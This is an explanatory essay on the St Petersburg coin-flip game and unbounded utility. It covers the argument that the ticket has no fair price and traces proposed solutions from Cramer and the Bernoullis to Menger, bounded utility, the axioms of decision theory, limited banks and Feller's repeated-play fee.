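# Why a game that always pays can have no fair price: the St Petersburg game and unbounded utility

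## The game, and the argument that no price is right

The St Petersburg game, a gamble on coin flips, is one of the oldest puzzles in decision theory, the study of how people ought to choose when they do not know how things will turn out. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a version of it in a letter of 1713. It takes its name from the journal of the Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg, where his cousin Daniel published a proposed solution in 1738. The player always wins a finite prize, but the usual method for working out what a gamble is worth gives no finite answer. In 2021, two philosophers published an argument that, on assumptions that look harmless, a ticket for the game has no right price, finite or infinite.

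Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have proposed many solutions. Some replaced dollars with a measure of how much they matter to the player, and some objected that no bank could pay the larger prizes. Others wrote new rules for comparing such gambles. More recently, they have looked for the source of the problem in combining the idea that there is no limit to how good an outcome can be with the idea that a person should always prefer an option that cannot turn out worse than its rival and might turn out better.

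### The rules

Someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads. The player wins 2 dollars if this happens on the first flip, 4 dollars on the second, 8 dollars on the third, and in general 2^n dollars on flip *n*. The player buys a ticket beforehand and owes nothing afterwards.

The first heads comes on flip *n* if the coin lands tails *n* − 1 times and then heads, which has probability 1/2^n. So most plays are short and pay little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that the player wins no more than 2 dollars half of the time, and no more than 4 dollars three quarters of the time. The first heads takes two flips on average.

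The coin could land tails for ever. The probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so an endless run of tails has probability zero. Probability zero does not mean impossible, so the rules have to cover this case, and the usual convention is that the player then gets nothing. A "certain" win in this game means a win with probability one.

Some authors start the prizes at 1 dollar, not 2. That halves every figure that follows and makes no difference to the reasoning.

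### Expected value and fair price

The standard way to value a gamble is to calculate its expected value, which is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A die that pays its face in dollars has an expected value of $3.50, because the six payoffs add up to $21 and each has a probability of one sixth. The average payoff over a great many rolls will very probably be close to $3.50, although no single roll pays that amount.

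A fair price is a sure amount that a person values exactly as much as the ticket. It depends on what that person wants, whereas the expected value can be worked out from the rules of the game alone. A cautious person might be happy to sell the die ticket for 3 dollars. For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the expected value, the fair price is 3.50 dollars, the same as the expected value. It is easy to treat the two as the same in general, and *Limit theorems for a generalized St Petersburg game* describes the expected value as the natural fair price of a ticket.

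The St Petersburg game has no finite expected value. The first possible outcome contributes 1/2 × 2 = 1 dollar, and the second contributes 1/4 × 4 = 1 dollar. Each time the chance halves, the prize doubles, so every possible length of the game adds another dollar. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit.

Textbooks describe the game's expected value differently, though the difference is only one of wording. LibreTexts' *Expected Value of Discrete Random Variables*, part of an online statistics course, defines a gamble's expected value only when the sum converges to a finite total, so it concludes that the St Petersburg payment has none. Joyce (2014), in *Expectation*, a set of university course notes, says the same game has an infinite expectation.

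### A game with no top prize that costs 2 dollars

Unlimited prizes and a guaranteed win are not enough to rule out a fair price. Suppose a game with the same coin pays *n* dollars if the first heads comes on flip *n*, so the player gets 1 dollar if it comes on the first flip, 2 dollars if it comes on the second, and so on. This game always pays and has no top prize, but its expected value is 2 dollars.

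| First heads on flip | Probability | St Petersburg prize | Adds to expected value | Dollar-a-flip prize | Adds to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 | $1 | $0.50 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 | $2 | $0.50 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 | $3 | $0.375 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | $1 | $4 | $0.25 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $1,024 | $1 | $10 | about $0.01 |

The expected payout is 2 dollars. Every player collects a first dollar, half reach a second flip and collect another, a quarter collect a third, and so on, which gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. A risk-neutral buyer would therefore consider 2 dollars a fair price for the ticket, although it could in principle pay a billion.

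The two games also differ in what remains after a first flip of tails. In the dollar-a-flip game, the player then faces the same game with every prize one dollar higher. If the ticket has a value *v*, and if raising every prize by a dollar raises that value by a dollar, then *v* = ½ × 1 + ½ × (*v* + 1), which gives *v* = 2. In the St Petersburg game, the player who has flipped tails faces the same game with every prize doubled. If doubling the prizes doubles the ticket's value, then *v* = ½ × 2 + ½ × 2*v*, which simplifies to *v* = 1 + *v* and has no finite solution.

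Exponentially growing prizes don't always make the expected value infinite either. A game that paid 1.5^n dollars would have an expected value of 3 dollars. The prizes have to grow fast enough to make up for the shrinking probabilities, and the doubling in the St Petersburg game does so exactly.

### Every finite price is too low

A sceptic could refuse to draw any conclusion from an infinite sum. In *Infinite Prospects* (2020; journal version 2021), the philosophers Russell and Isaacs give an argument that doesn't use the sum. They imagine a woman named Lin who finds a St Petersburg ticket on eBay and wonders how much to bid.

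Lin values money linearly, so doubling an amount doubles its value to her, however large the amount. She is risk-neutral about gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, so such a gamble is worth its expected value to her. She also respects dominance, meaning that she prefers one option to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and has some chance of turning out better. For example, she prefers a ticket that pays 5 dollars on heads and 3 on tails to one that pays 5 on heads and 1 on tails. She applies dominance to gambles with infinitely many outcomes too, but she does not assume that expected value is the right guide there.

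To understand the full game, Lin looks at shortened versions of it. The truncated game of length *n* follows the St Petersburg rules for up to *n* flips and pays nothing if none lands heads. With a length of three, the prizes are 2, 4 and 8 dollars, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and there is a 1/8 chance of nothing. The expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 dollars. Similarly, the ten-flip game is worth 10 dollars and the *n*-flip game *n* dollars. Lin has no doubt about these values because the games are ordinary gambles with finitely many outcomes.

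Suppose the full game and its *n*-flip version use the same coin flips. If heads comes within *n* flips, both pay the same prize. Otherwise the truncated game pays nothing, while the full game continues and pays at least 2^(n+1) dollars when heads comes. If heads never comes, both pay nothing. The full game therefore never pays less than the truncated one, and with probability 1/2^n it pays more. By dominance Lin prefers the full game, so it is worth strictly more than *n* dollars to her.

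The number *n* was arbitrary, so by the same reasoning the full ticket is worth more to Lin than any finite price. If the seller asks 100 dollars, for example, she can compare the ticket with the 100-flip game, which is worth exactly 100 dollars to her and is not as good as the full ticket.

Russell and Isaacs credit this half of the argument to Hájek and Nover's *Perplexing Expectations* (2006), a paper mainly about a related gamble. They described the St Petersburg game as the limit of its truncated versions. The full game is worth at least as much as each truncated version, and the values of those versions increase without bound. Hájek and Nover concluded that it is worth paying any finite amount to play.

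### An infinite price is too high

Russell and Isaacs argue against the obvious inference that if every finite price is too low, the fair price must be infinite.

Suppose Lin owns something worth more to her than any finite sum of money, such as an infinite fortune (if such a thing makes sense), a priceless artwork, or true love. If she trades it for a ticket to the St Petersburg game, she is sure to receive only a finite amount. It may be 2 dollars or a number with a thousand digits, but she would rather have what she gave up. Keeping it is better on every possible run of the coin, including the endless run of tails that pays nothing. Dominance, the same rule that pushed the price above every finite sum, therefore implies that she should not make the trade and that an infinite price is too high.

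So no price for the ticket is right. Anything Lin could offer is either worth no more to her than some finite sum, which makes it too little, or worth more to her than every finite sum, which makes it too much.

Some things lack an exact price only because no coin of the right value exists. A bet that pays 1 dollar if a die comes up six, and otherwise nothing, is worth a sixth of a dollar to Lin, and no mint issues a coin for that amount. If one did, Lin could pay the exact price. Russell and Isaacs point out that no new coin would help with the St Petersburg ticket, because any new object would also be worth either less or more than the ticket. Their conclusion applies only to sure things. A second St Petersburg ticket, played with a different coin, might be a fair exchange for the first.

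### What Lin's bids would look like

Suppose Lin buys the ticket for 100 dollars. A first heads on the sixth flip pays 64 dollars and one on the seventh pays 128, so she profits only if the first six flips all land tails, which has probability 1/64. Otherwise she loses between 36 and 98 dollars. If the ticket costs 1,000,000 dollars, she profits only if the first heads comes on flip 20 or later, since 2^19 is 524,288 and 2^20 is 1,048,576. This requires the first nineteen flips to all land tails, which has probability 1/524,288. Half of the time, the first flip lands heads and she gets back 2 dollars.

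By Lin's standards, both purchases are bargains. In the 100-flip game, $81 of the $100 expected value comes from runs in which the first heads arrives on flip 20 or later, which has a probability of about one in half a million. The top prize is more than 10^30 dollars.

Most people would balk at this, but that part of their discomfort doesn't come from the game being infinite. Pruss (2023), in *Is St Petersburg really a paradox of infinity?*, shows this with prizes in days of fun. If the full game has infinite value, it seems worth a decade of torture to play it, which is absurd. But some truncated version, with a fixed limit on the number of flips, already has enough expected value to outweigh the torture, so the same absurdity arises without infinity. Pruss adds that it is even odder to accept the torture for the truncated game, because the full game dominates it.

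Each truncated game has a fair price for Lin, but the full game does not. The game of a million flips is worth exactly a million dollars to her, and she would be content to buy or sell at that price, even though it looks absurd.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on the game often move from the claim that its expected value is infinite to the claim that one should pay any finite price for it. From there they conclude either that it has no fair price or that its fair price is infinite. These claims are separate and rest on different grounds.

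The infinite expected value is calculated from the payoffs and their probabilities, and no one has to act on that calculation alone. Someone who values a second million dollars much less than the first can accept the whole calculation and still refuse to pay more than 20 dollars.

The claim that one should pay any finite price is a claim about choice. It needs a premise about what the buyer values, such as Lin's linear attitude to money, and a rule that connects those values to the full game. If the rule is to maximise expected value, the conclusion follows from the infinite sum. Lin instead reaches it using dominance and the truncated games, without treating infinity as a quantity.

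To show that no price is exactly fair, we must also rule out an infinite price, a step people often miss. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), for instance, argues that the fair price for a risk-neutral player should be infinite because the payoff has an infinite mean. But if a fair price is one at which the buyer neither gains nor loses, an infinite price cannot be fair for someone like Lin, who would be certain to regret paying it.

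Giving the ticket a more precise infinite value does not solve the problem. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, a system that adds infinite numbers of many different sizes to the ordinary ones, and assigns the St Petersburg gamble a specific infinite expected value. One advantage over the single symbol ∞ is that a half chance of a ticket is worth half as much as a ticket, rather than the same amount. But a possession certain to be worth that infinite amount would still be worth more than every prize in the game, so Lin would not trade it for a ticket. Russell and Isaacs conclude more generally that the ticket has no utility for Lin, meaning that no number measures how much it is worth to her, whether in the reals, the hyperreals or any richer system.

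The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the puzzle as three incompatible statements: the amount it is rational to pay is higher than every finite amount, the buyer knows that the winnings will be finite, and it is not rational to knowingly pay more than one will receive. These statements are compatible if the first means that every finite price is worth paying. A buyer who pays 100 dollars, for example, does not know that she will lose, because she has a 1 in 64 chance of coming out ahead. Only a price above every finite sum would make the loss certain, and Lin refuses such prices. She therefore does not contradict herself, though there is no price at which she would be indifferent.

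That is still uncomfortable once we consider the seller. Suppose the seller has the same preferences as Lin. At any finite price, the seller gives up something worth more than the payment, and at an infinite price, Lin pays more than the game is worth. So even though they agree about the rules, the odds and the value of money, there is no price that both would consider fair.

### What the argument takes for granted

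The first half of the argument relies heavily on dominance. Hájek and Nover (2008) report in *Complex Expectations* that Terrence Fine showed that any finite valuation of the St Petersburg game is consistent with the standard axioms of decision theory. Somebody could price the ticket at 7 dollars without violating any of them. That price would violate dominance, however, because the eight-flip game is worth 8 dollars by ordinary expected value and the full game never pays less than the eight-flip game does. Anyone who wants to keep a finite price, while agreeing with Lin about money and about finite gambles, has to explain why it is reasonable to pay more for a shortened game that never pays out more than the full one and sometimes pays out less.

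Russell and Isaacs also assume completeness, meaning that of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. This lets them sort everything Lin could offer into "too little" and "too much". Without it, Lin might rank a painting neither above, below, nor level with 1,000 dollars, and the sorting would fail. Such a painting would still not be a fair price, though. If Lin valued something exactly as much as the ticket, it would also be worth more than any finite sum, because the ticket is. It would then be better than every prize in the game, and so, by dominance, better than the ticket, which contradicts the assumption that they were equal. Giving up completeness therefore lets Lin say that some prices are neither too high nor too low, but it does not make any price right.

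The remaining assumption, that money keeps its full value however much one has, seems the least true of real people. Russell and Isaacs themselves call Lin "quirky" for valuing money this way. This assumption was also the first to be attacked, in the 1720s and 1730s.

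## 1713 to the 1970s: utility in place of dollars, and a ceiling on utility

When Nicolaus Bernoulli first described the game, mathematicians took the fair price of a gamble to be its expected value, which was the same for everyone, whatever the money was worth to the person who won it. Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, traces this rule to Christiaan Huygens, who wrote in 1657 that choosing blindly between a hand holding 3 shillings and a hand holding 7 is the same as having 5 shillings. Daniel Bernoulli later pointed out that the rule assumes two people who face identical risks have equal reason to hope, so the risk must be worth the same to both.

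### The letters of 1713 and 1714

Nicolaus put the puzzle to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort on 9 September 1713, using a die instead of a coin. In one problem, a player throws until a six comes up and receives as many coins as there were throws. In the next, the prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Montmort replied that the problems were not difficult because one only had to sum a series, but he did not sum it. Richard Pulskamp translated the letters in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013).

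Nicolaus worked out the values himself in February 1714. Let *x* be the value of the game in which the prize rises by one coin with each throw. The player has a 1/6 chance of winning one coin by rolling a six on the first throw. Otherwise the player faces the same game with every prize one coin higher, which is worth *x* + 1. So *x* = (1 + 5(*x* + 1))/6, which gives *x* = 6 coins. If the prizes double instead, a player who doesn't roll a six faces a game worth 2*x*, so *x* = (1 + 10*x*)/6, which gives *x* = −1/4.

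A game that always pays is not worth minus a quarter of a coin. Nicolaus considered reading the negative number as a quantity beyond infinity, but saw that this fails too. The player would have to pay an infinite sum and would then always lose, because a six is practically certain to come after finitely many throws. The second half of the argument about Lin makes the same point nearly three centuries later. Nicolaus concluded that the expected value is not always the just price, and suggested that people should count very small probabilities as zero. Montmort could not bring himself to give up the expected-value rule.

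### Cramer's two prices

The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer wrote to Nicolaus from London in May 1728. He replaced the die with a coin, set the prizes at 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, and said that no sensible person would pay 20 coins to play. He explained that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. He said that an enormous prize on the hundredth flip would please him no more than 10 or 20 million coins.

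He first turned this into a ceiling. If no prize is worth more than 2^24 coins (16,777,216), the first 24 possible outcomes add half a coin each, making 12. The later outcomes have a combined probability of 1/2^24 and each counts as 2^24 coins, so together they add one more. The ticket is then worth 13 coins. In the game that pays 2^n dollars, every prize is twice as large, so if the ceiling is doubled too, the ticket is worth 26 dollars.

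Cramer did not think this quite right, because 100 million coins do give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times as much. So in a postscript he tried the square root: four times the money gives twice the satisfaction. For prizes of 2^n dollars, the expected satisfaction is

1/2 × √2 + 1/4 × √4 + 1/8 × √8 + … = 1/√2 + 1/2 + 1/(2√2) + … = √2 + 1,

or about 2.41. The price is the sum that gives exactly this much satisfaction, which is 2.41 squared, or about 5.83 dollars. Cramer's own prizes were half as large, so his answer was half as large: 2.9 coins. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 2.9 as the expected utility, but it is the price in coins. The expected utility on his scale is about 1.71.)

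Lin valued the *n*-flip truncated game at *n* dollars, so her values rose past every price. Cramer's square root blocks the argument at that step. A person with this utility function values the ten-flip game at about 5.47 dollars and no truncated game at more than 5.83. Dominance still places the full game above all the truncated games, but it no longer pushes the price up without limit.

Nicolaus was not persuaded. He answered that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they feel sure of losing them, whatever they think about the usefulness of millions.

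### Daniel Bernoulli and the player's fortune

Daniel Bernoulli was at the Academy in St Petersburg when Nicolaus asked for his opinion of the puzzle in October 1728. He sent back a draft in 1731, written before he knew of Cramer's letter, and published it in 1738. Louise Sommer's English translation appeared as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954).

Bernoulli began with a ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A very poor man who owned it could sensibly sell it for 9,000 ducats, while a rich man would be foolish to refuse it at that price. The ticket therefore has no single value for both men. Its value depends on utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to a particular person. Bernoulli valued a gamble by working out its expected utility and then finding the sure gain with the same utility.

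He also proposed a formula in which the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already has. If one man lives on 5,000 ducats a year and another on 5,000 half-ducats, a ducat means to the first what a half-ducat means to the second. For a person with wealth *x*, a small gain d*x* adds *b* d*x*/*x* to utility, where *b* is a constant. Adding up these small gains makes utility a logarithm of wealth, so going from 100 dollars to 200 is worth the same as going from a million to two million.

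The calculation is easiest if utility is the logarithm of the prize alone, ignoring what the player already owns. The logarithm of 2^n is *n* times the logarithm of 2, so each further flip adds the same amount of utility, as each one adds a dollar in the dollar-a-flip game. Since the first heads takes two flips on average, the expected utility is twice the logarithm of 2, or the logarithm of 4, so the fair price is 4 dollars.

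Bernoulli himself applied the logarithm to the player's total wealth. With a fortune of *w* dollars, the ticket is worth *D* dollars to someone who already holds it, where

*w* + *D* = (*w* + 2)^(1/2) × (*w* + 4)^(1/4) × (*w* + 8)^(1/8) × …

For his own prizes, which started at 1 ducat, he found that the ticket was worth exactly 2 ducats to a man with nothing, about 3 to a man with 10 ducats, about 4 to a man with 100 and about 6 to a man with 1,000. Doubling the prizes and the fortunes doubles the values, and a finer calculation gives these figures for the game that pays 2^n dollars:

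| Fortune beforehand | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|
| nothing | $4.00 |
| $20 | about $6.10 |
| $200 | about $8.80 |
| $2,000 | about $11.90 |
| $1,000,000 | about $20.90 |

The four-dollar price is thus the value for someone who owns nothing else. The price rises with the player's fortune because a logarithm is almost a straight line over sums that are small compared with that fortune. To a millionaire, 2 dollars and 1,024 dollars are both small sums, so the early flips add nearly a dollar each, as they do for Lin. The contributions start to shrink quickly only when the prizes approach a million, at about the twentieth flip. Once a fortune is fairly large, doubling it adds about one dollar to the price. Bernoulli remarked that a man would need a tremendous fortune before it made sense to pay 20 ducats for the ticket with his smaller prizes. The fortune required by his formula is nearly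 300 billion ducats.

The theory also explained choices about insurance and gambling. Suppose a Petersburg merchant is expecting a cargo worth 10,000 rubles, five ships in a hundred are lost, and an insurer charges 800 rubles to cover it. The premium exceeds the expected loss of 500 rubles, but Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should pay it if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles. Under the theory, even a fair bet is a bad one. If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair coin, each ends up with a prospect worth less than 87 ducats.

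Nicolaus read the draft and called it most ingenious, but he said it did not solve the problem. He was asking what one player justly owes another for the advantage of the game. If two players stake equal sums on equal terms, the game is fair, even though by Daniel's reckoning the pain of losing outweighs the pleasure of winning for both. Daniel reported the objection in print as a distinction between a man weighing his own prospects and a judge weighing them for him. Lin's fair price is the first kind, based on the player's own prospects. Nicolaus's objection still applies to anyone who offers 4 dollars as the price a court should set.

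### Menger's larger prizes

For nearly two centuries, utility seemed to solve the puzzle, but the Viennese mathematician Karl Menger saw that it solved only the game as Nicolaus and Cramer had written it. According to his note in *The role of uncertainty in economics* (Menger 1979), he had essentially finished his essay by 1923 and read it to the Viennese Economic Society in 1927. It was not published until 1934. One editor had refused it because it contained too many formulas, according to *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger*.

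Logarithmic utility gives the ticket a modest price because each doubling of the prize adds the same amount of utility. But the prizes could grow faster, with the game paying 10^(2^n) dollars if the first heads comes on flip *n*. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of the prize in dollars, each prize's utility is its number of zeros.

| First heads on flip | Probability | Prize | Utility | Adds to expected utility |
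|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $100 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $10,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $100,000,000 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $10^16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $10^1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

The last column is the one from the original game, with units of utility in place of dollars, and its sum has no limit. Counting the player's other wealth does not make the sum finite, since it only makes each utility a little larger. Cramer's square root is even easier to defeat, because prizes of 4^n dollars have square roots of 2^n.

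The new game has no fair price either. If it stops after *n* flips and pays 1 dollar, which has utility 0, when no heads has come up, its expected utility is *n*, the same as that of a sure 10^n dollars. The ten-flip version is therefore as good to this player as a sure 10 billion dollars, although it pays 100 dollars half of the time. The rest of the argument is the same as for Lin.

Menger's construction works for every unbounded utility function. For each *n* there is some prize worth at least 2^n units of utility, and a St Petersburg game with those prizes has no finite expected utility. Modern writers therefore usually state the prizes directly in units of utility instead of dollars. Seidl (2013), in *The St. Petersburg Paradox at 300*, explains that transforming the winnings or their utilities can remove the paradox, and another transformation can bring it back.

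Economists accepted this almost without dissent. Paul Samuelson teased Menger for talking about what "normal" and "sane" people would do, but in 1977 still judged that the paper "stands above all criticism". Peters disagrees. For a player with fortune *W* and logarithmic utility, Menger set the prizes at *W* × e^(2^n) − *W*, and he thought it obvious that nobody normal would risk a whole fortune on the game. But the smallest prize is more than six times the player's fortune, so someone who pays everything for a ticket cannot end up poorer.

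The more serious charge in *Menger 1934 revisited* is that Menger counted the player's gains but left out what the player gives up. Daniel Bernoulli's calculation subtracts the utility a buyer loses at the moment of purchase. Because a logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, no prizes, however large, can justify paying one's entire fortune. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) defends the logarithm against Menger in much the same way.

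Peters is right to reject the claim that a buyer with logarithmic utility will pay "any finite price", because the price cannot exceed the buyer's wealth. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replied that comparing the game with an arbitrarily large sure payoff restores Menger's proof. With logarithmic utility and Menger's prizes, a player offered either a free ticket or a sure sum will take the ticket, however large the sum, so the ticket still has no fair price.

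### Putting a ceiling on utility

The remedy that followed was to require that utility be bounded, which means that no outcome, however good, is worth more than some fixed amount. The proof that this works is one line long. If every utility lies between 0 and *M*, then

*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*u*₃ + … ≤ *M* × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …) = *M*,

because the probabilities add up to 1. The sum cannot pass *M*, whatever prizes the game offers. The outcomes need a floor too, or somebody could build the same game out of losses.

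An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calculates the ticket's value if utility equals dollars up to 100 and then stops rising. The first six possible outcomes each add one unit to the expected utility. All longer runs have a combined probability of 1/64 and count as 100, which adds about 1.56, so the ticket is worth about 7.56 dollars. That ceiling is absurdly low, since it makes 100 dollars as good as a million. With a ceiling of 16 million dollars, the price is close to 25 dollars, which the philosopher Ian Hacking guessed few people would pay.

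Utility can also keep rising for ever and still have a ceiling. For example, a person might give *x* dollars a utility of 1 − 1/*x*, for sums of a dollar or more. More money is always better for this person, but no sum reaches a utility of 1. The St Petersburg game has an expected utility of 1 − (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, the same as the utility of 3 dollars, so the game is worth 3 dollars to them. Menger's game with prizes of 10^(2^n) is worth about 199 dollars to the same person.

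Both games now have an exact fair price. Any utility function that rises smoothly towards a ceiling gives every game with money prizes such a price. Every prize has a utility below the ceiling, so the game's expected utility is also below it, and some sure sum has exactly that utility.

The ceiling also has a drawback. Menger's game pays 100 dollars half of the time, and the person just described would never pay more than 200 dollars to play, however large the other prizes became. Someone with a higher ceiling would also reach a limit, but later. *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* reports that Samuelson found a limit of this kind psychologically plausible. The older encyclopedia entry objects that the plausible cases concern money. A person with 16 million dollars may be able to buy everything that money can buy and still want friends, and then strangers, to be as fortunate.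 The entry also objects that the main reason given for the ceiling is that it removes the paradox. Others later objected that a ceiling leads to odd advice about very long lives.

In 1974 Ryan pointed out that a ceiling on utility rules out many of the most convenient utility functions, including the logarithm, and Kenneth Arrow admitted that Menger's result "clearly meets with a good deal of resistance". Menger himself did not think a ceiling explained how people gamble. He believed that most people underrate very small and very large probabilities and overrate middling ones, and that the amount a person needs to live on also matters. Even so, in *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019), Muller and Marwala still count a ceiling among the most favoured explanations.

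### What the axioms require

A better reason for a ceiling on utility would not depend on the St Petersburg game. The natural place to look for one is the axioms of decision theory, which are general conditions on a person's preferences. The best known come from the 1947 edition of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They assumed that a person can rank any two gambles, that these rankings never form a cycle, and that mixing each of two gambles in the same proportion with a third leaves their order unchanged. They also assumed continuity, meaning that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. They proved that such a person chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

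The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that these axioms already imply a ceiling, because no prize can have infinite utility. If one did, any chance of winning it, with 1 dollar otherwise, would be better than a certain 2 dollars. No mixture of 1 dollar and that prize would then be exactly as good as 2 dollars, which would violate continuity.

This rules out a prize of infinite value, but it leaves room for an endless list of finite prizes, each worth more than the last. Lin, for example, maximises expected dollars among gambles with finitely many outcomes. She satisfies every one of the axioms, yet her utility has no ceiling. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, so it does not apply to the St Petersburg ticket. That is also why Terrence Fine could show that any finite price for the ticket is consistent with the standard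 axioms.

Lin prefers the ticket to every sum of money. She prefers even a one-in-a-million chance of it to 2 dollars, because the ticket is better than a truncated game worth many millions. Continuity therefore fails when the options include 1 dollar, 2 dollars and the ticket. Anyone who wants the axioms to hold for infinite gambles as well must give up unbounded utility.

The American statistician Leonard Savage wanted his axioms to cover infinite gambles. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among acts. An act fixes a consequence for every way the world might turn out, and it may have infinitely many possible consequences. In 1970 Peter Fishburn proved, in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, that Savage's axioms imply bounded utility.

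Two tickets illustrate the conflict. Suppose utility has no ceiling. One ticket is the St Petersburg game with prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in units of utility. The other is identical except that its first prize is slightly better. The improved ticket pays more if the coin lands heads at once and the same otherwise, so it is strictly better. Yet by the argument from truncated games, the ordinary ticket is better than every prize the improved ticket could pay. Under one of Savage's axioms, a person who likes one act at least as much as every consequence of a second act must like the first act at least as much as the second. The ordinary ticket is then at least as good as the improved one, which is a contradiction. With a ceiling on utility, the ordinary ticket is no longer better than every prize, and the contradiction cannot arise.

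Arrow had stated Menger's construction clearly in 1951, and in 1970 he recommended bounded utility because he thought the St Petersburg paradox could not be avoided without it. His own system used an axiom he called monotone continuity. Roughly, if a person strictly prefers one act to another, changing what happens in a sufficiently unlikely event does not reverse the preference.

Applied to the same two tickets, this means that the improved ticket, being strictly better, should stay better when it is cut off after a very long run of tails. But cutting it off makes it a finite gamble, and the uncut ordinary ticket beats every finite gamble of that kind. Arrow's argument therefore assumes that a person can rank infinite gambles, and that a remote enough possibility can never change which gamble a person prefers. Someone with unbounded utility has a direct reason to reject the second assumption,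 because for that person remote possibilities can be worth a great deal.

In 1977 Robert Aumann argued that the world's limited stock of goods does not remove the need for a ceiling on utility, because the game's prizes need not be goods. A ticket might lead to an experience unlike any the player has had, such as entering a monastery, climbing a mountain or doing research that could end in a spectacular discovery. Someone who replies that experiences cannot keep getting better for ever has accepted a ceiling on utility.

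None of these results forces a ceiling on anyone willing to give up an axiom. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions*, published in 1986, kept Savage's general approach but dropped the requirement that a person can rank every pair of acts, which the paper calls too strong. That was enough to allow unbounded utility. *Utility need not be bounded* changes the axioms differently and concludes that Savage's theorem gives no reason to believe in a ceiling. In that system the St Petersburg game is a legitimate act with infinite utility, so no sure amount of money is worth exactly as much as the ticket.

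## 1754 to the 2010s: limited banks, repeated play and what people pay

Cramer, Daniel Bernoulli and Menger all changed how the player values the prizes. Other writers kept a player who, like Lin, cares only about dollars, and either changed the game or played it many times to see what it paid. The French mathematician Alexis Fontaine objected in 1754 that whoever offers the game has limited money. He proposed stopping the game after 20 throws, a remedy that Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* dates to 1764.

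### A bank that can run out

Suppose the bank has 2^L dollars and hands over all of it if no heads comes within L flips. The first L outcomes still add one dollar each to the expected value. A run of L flips without heads has probability 1/2^L and pays 2^L dollars, so it adds one dollar more, and the ticket is worth L + 1 dollars. The truncated game of length L pays nothing in that last case, so it is worth only L dollars. In 1781 the Marquis de Condorcet published the same formula for the older game, whose prizes are half as large.

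If the bank has 2^20 dollars, about a million, the ticket is worth 21 dollars. If it has 2^40 dollars, about 1.1 trillion, the ticket is worth 41. Each doubling of the bank's fortune adds one dollar to the ticket's value. If the bank had 10^80 dollars, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, the ticket would be worth only about 267 dollars.

These prices are correct, but for a different game. The rules of the St Petersburg game do not mention a bank, and two tickets with the same rules would have different prices if a millionaire sold one and a government sold the other. Lin's argument also works with limited banks in place of the truncated games, and then the full game is worth more to her than L + 1 dollars, for every L. The formula is only a moderately good guide to behaviour, since its price for a game backed by a trillion dollars is well above the 25 dollars that Ian Hacking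 thought few people would pay.

Defenders of the limited bank answer that the full game is a fiction, because nobody could honestly offer it. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand suggested in 1889 that the bank could pay in something less scarce than coins, such as grains of sand or atoms of hydrogen. In 1960 Samuelson pointed out that shrinking the unit does not help, because the prizes have no upper limit and would eventually exceed any stock. Neugebauer notes that a central bank could print banknotes without limit, though they would lose value as it did so.

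*Infinite-mean models in risk management* gives a more practical reason for keeping the unlimited model. In the St Petersburg game, the chance of winning more than *x* dollars falls roughly in proportion to 1/*x*. Statisticians have found losses from nuclear accidents and cyberattacks whose chances fall even more slowly, and a model fitted to such data has no finite mean. The paper grants that the world's money is finite but argues that capping the model can give varying or misleading answers. The price of L + 1 dollars illustrates this, because it depends entirely on the cap. This is a good reason to study the unlimited game, but it does not answer the objection that nobody could sell a ticket for it.

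### Feller's fee

Condorcet also observed that a player could receive the expected value only by repeating the game. In ordinary games, the average payout settles at the expected value over many plays, which is a large part of the case for calling that value a fair price. In the St Petersburg game the average never settles, but it grows at a predictable rate.

The mathematician William Feller worked out that rate in 1945. He proved that if S is the total winnings from *n* games, then S divided by *n* log₂ *n* tends to 1 in probability. Here log₂ *n* is the number of times one must double 1 to reach *n*. The chance that the ratio differs from 1 by more than any fixed margin therefore shrinks to zero as *n* grows. On this basis a "fair" fee is about log₂ *n* dollars per game, so it depends on how many games the player will play.

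A rough count, like one the French naturalist Buffon used in 1777, gives the same figure. Out of 1,024 games, about 512 should end on the first flip and pay 2 dollars each, which makes 1,024 dollars. About 256 should pay 4 dollars each, which makes another 1,024, and so on down to a single game that pays 1,024 dollars. Together, the ten kinds of outcome pay 10,240 dollars, or 10 dollars a game.

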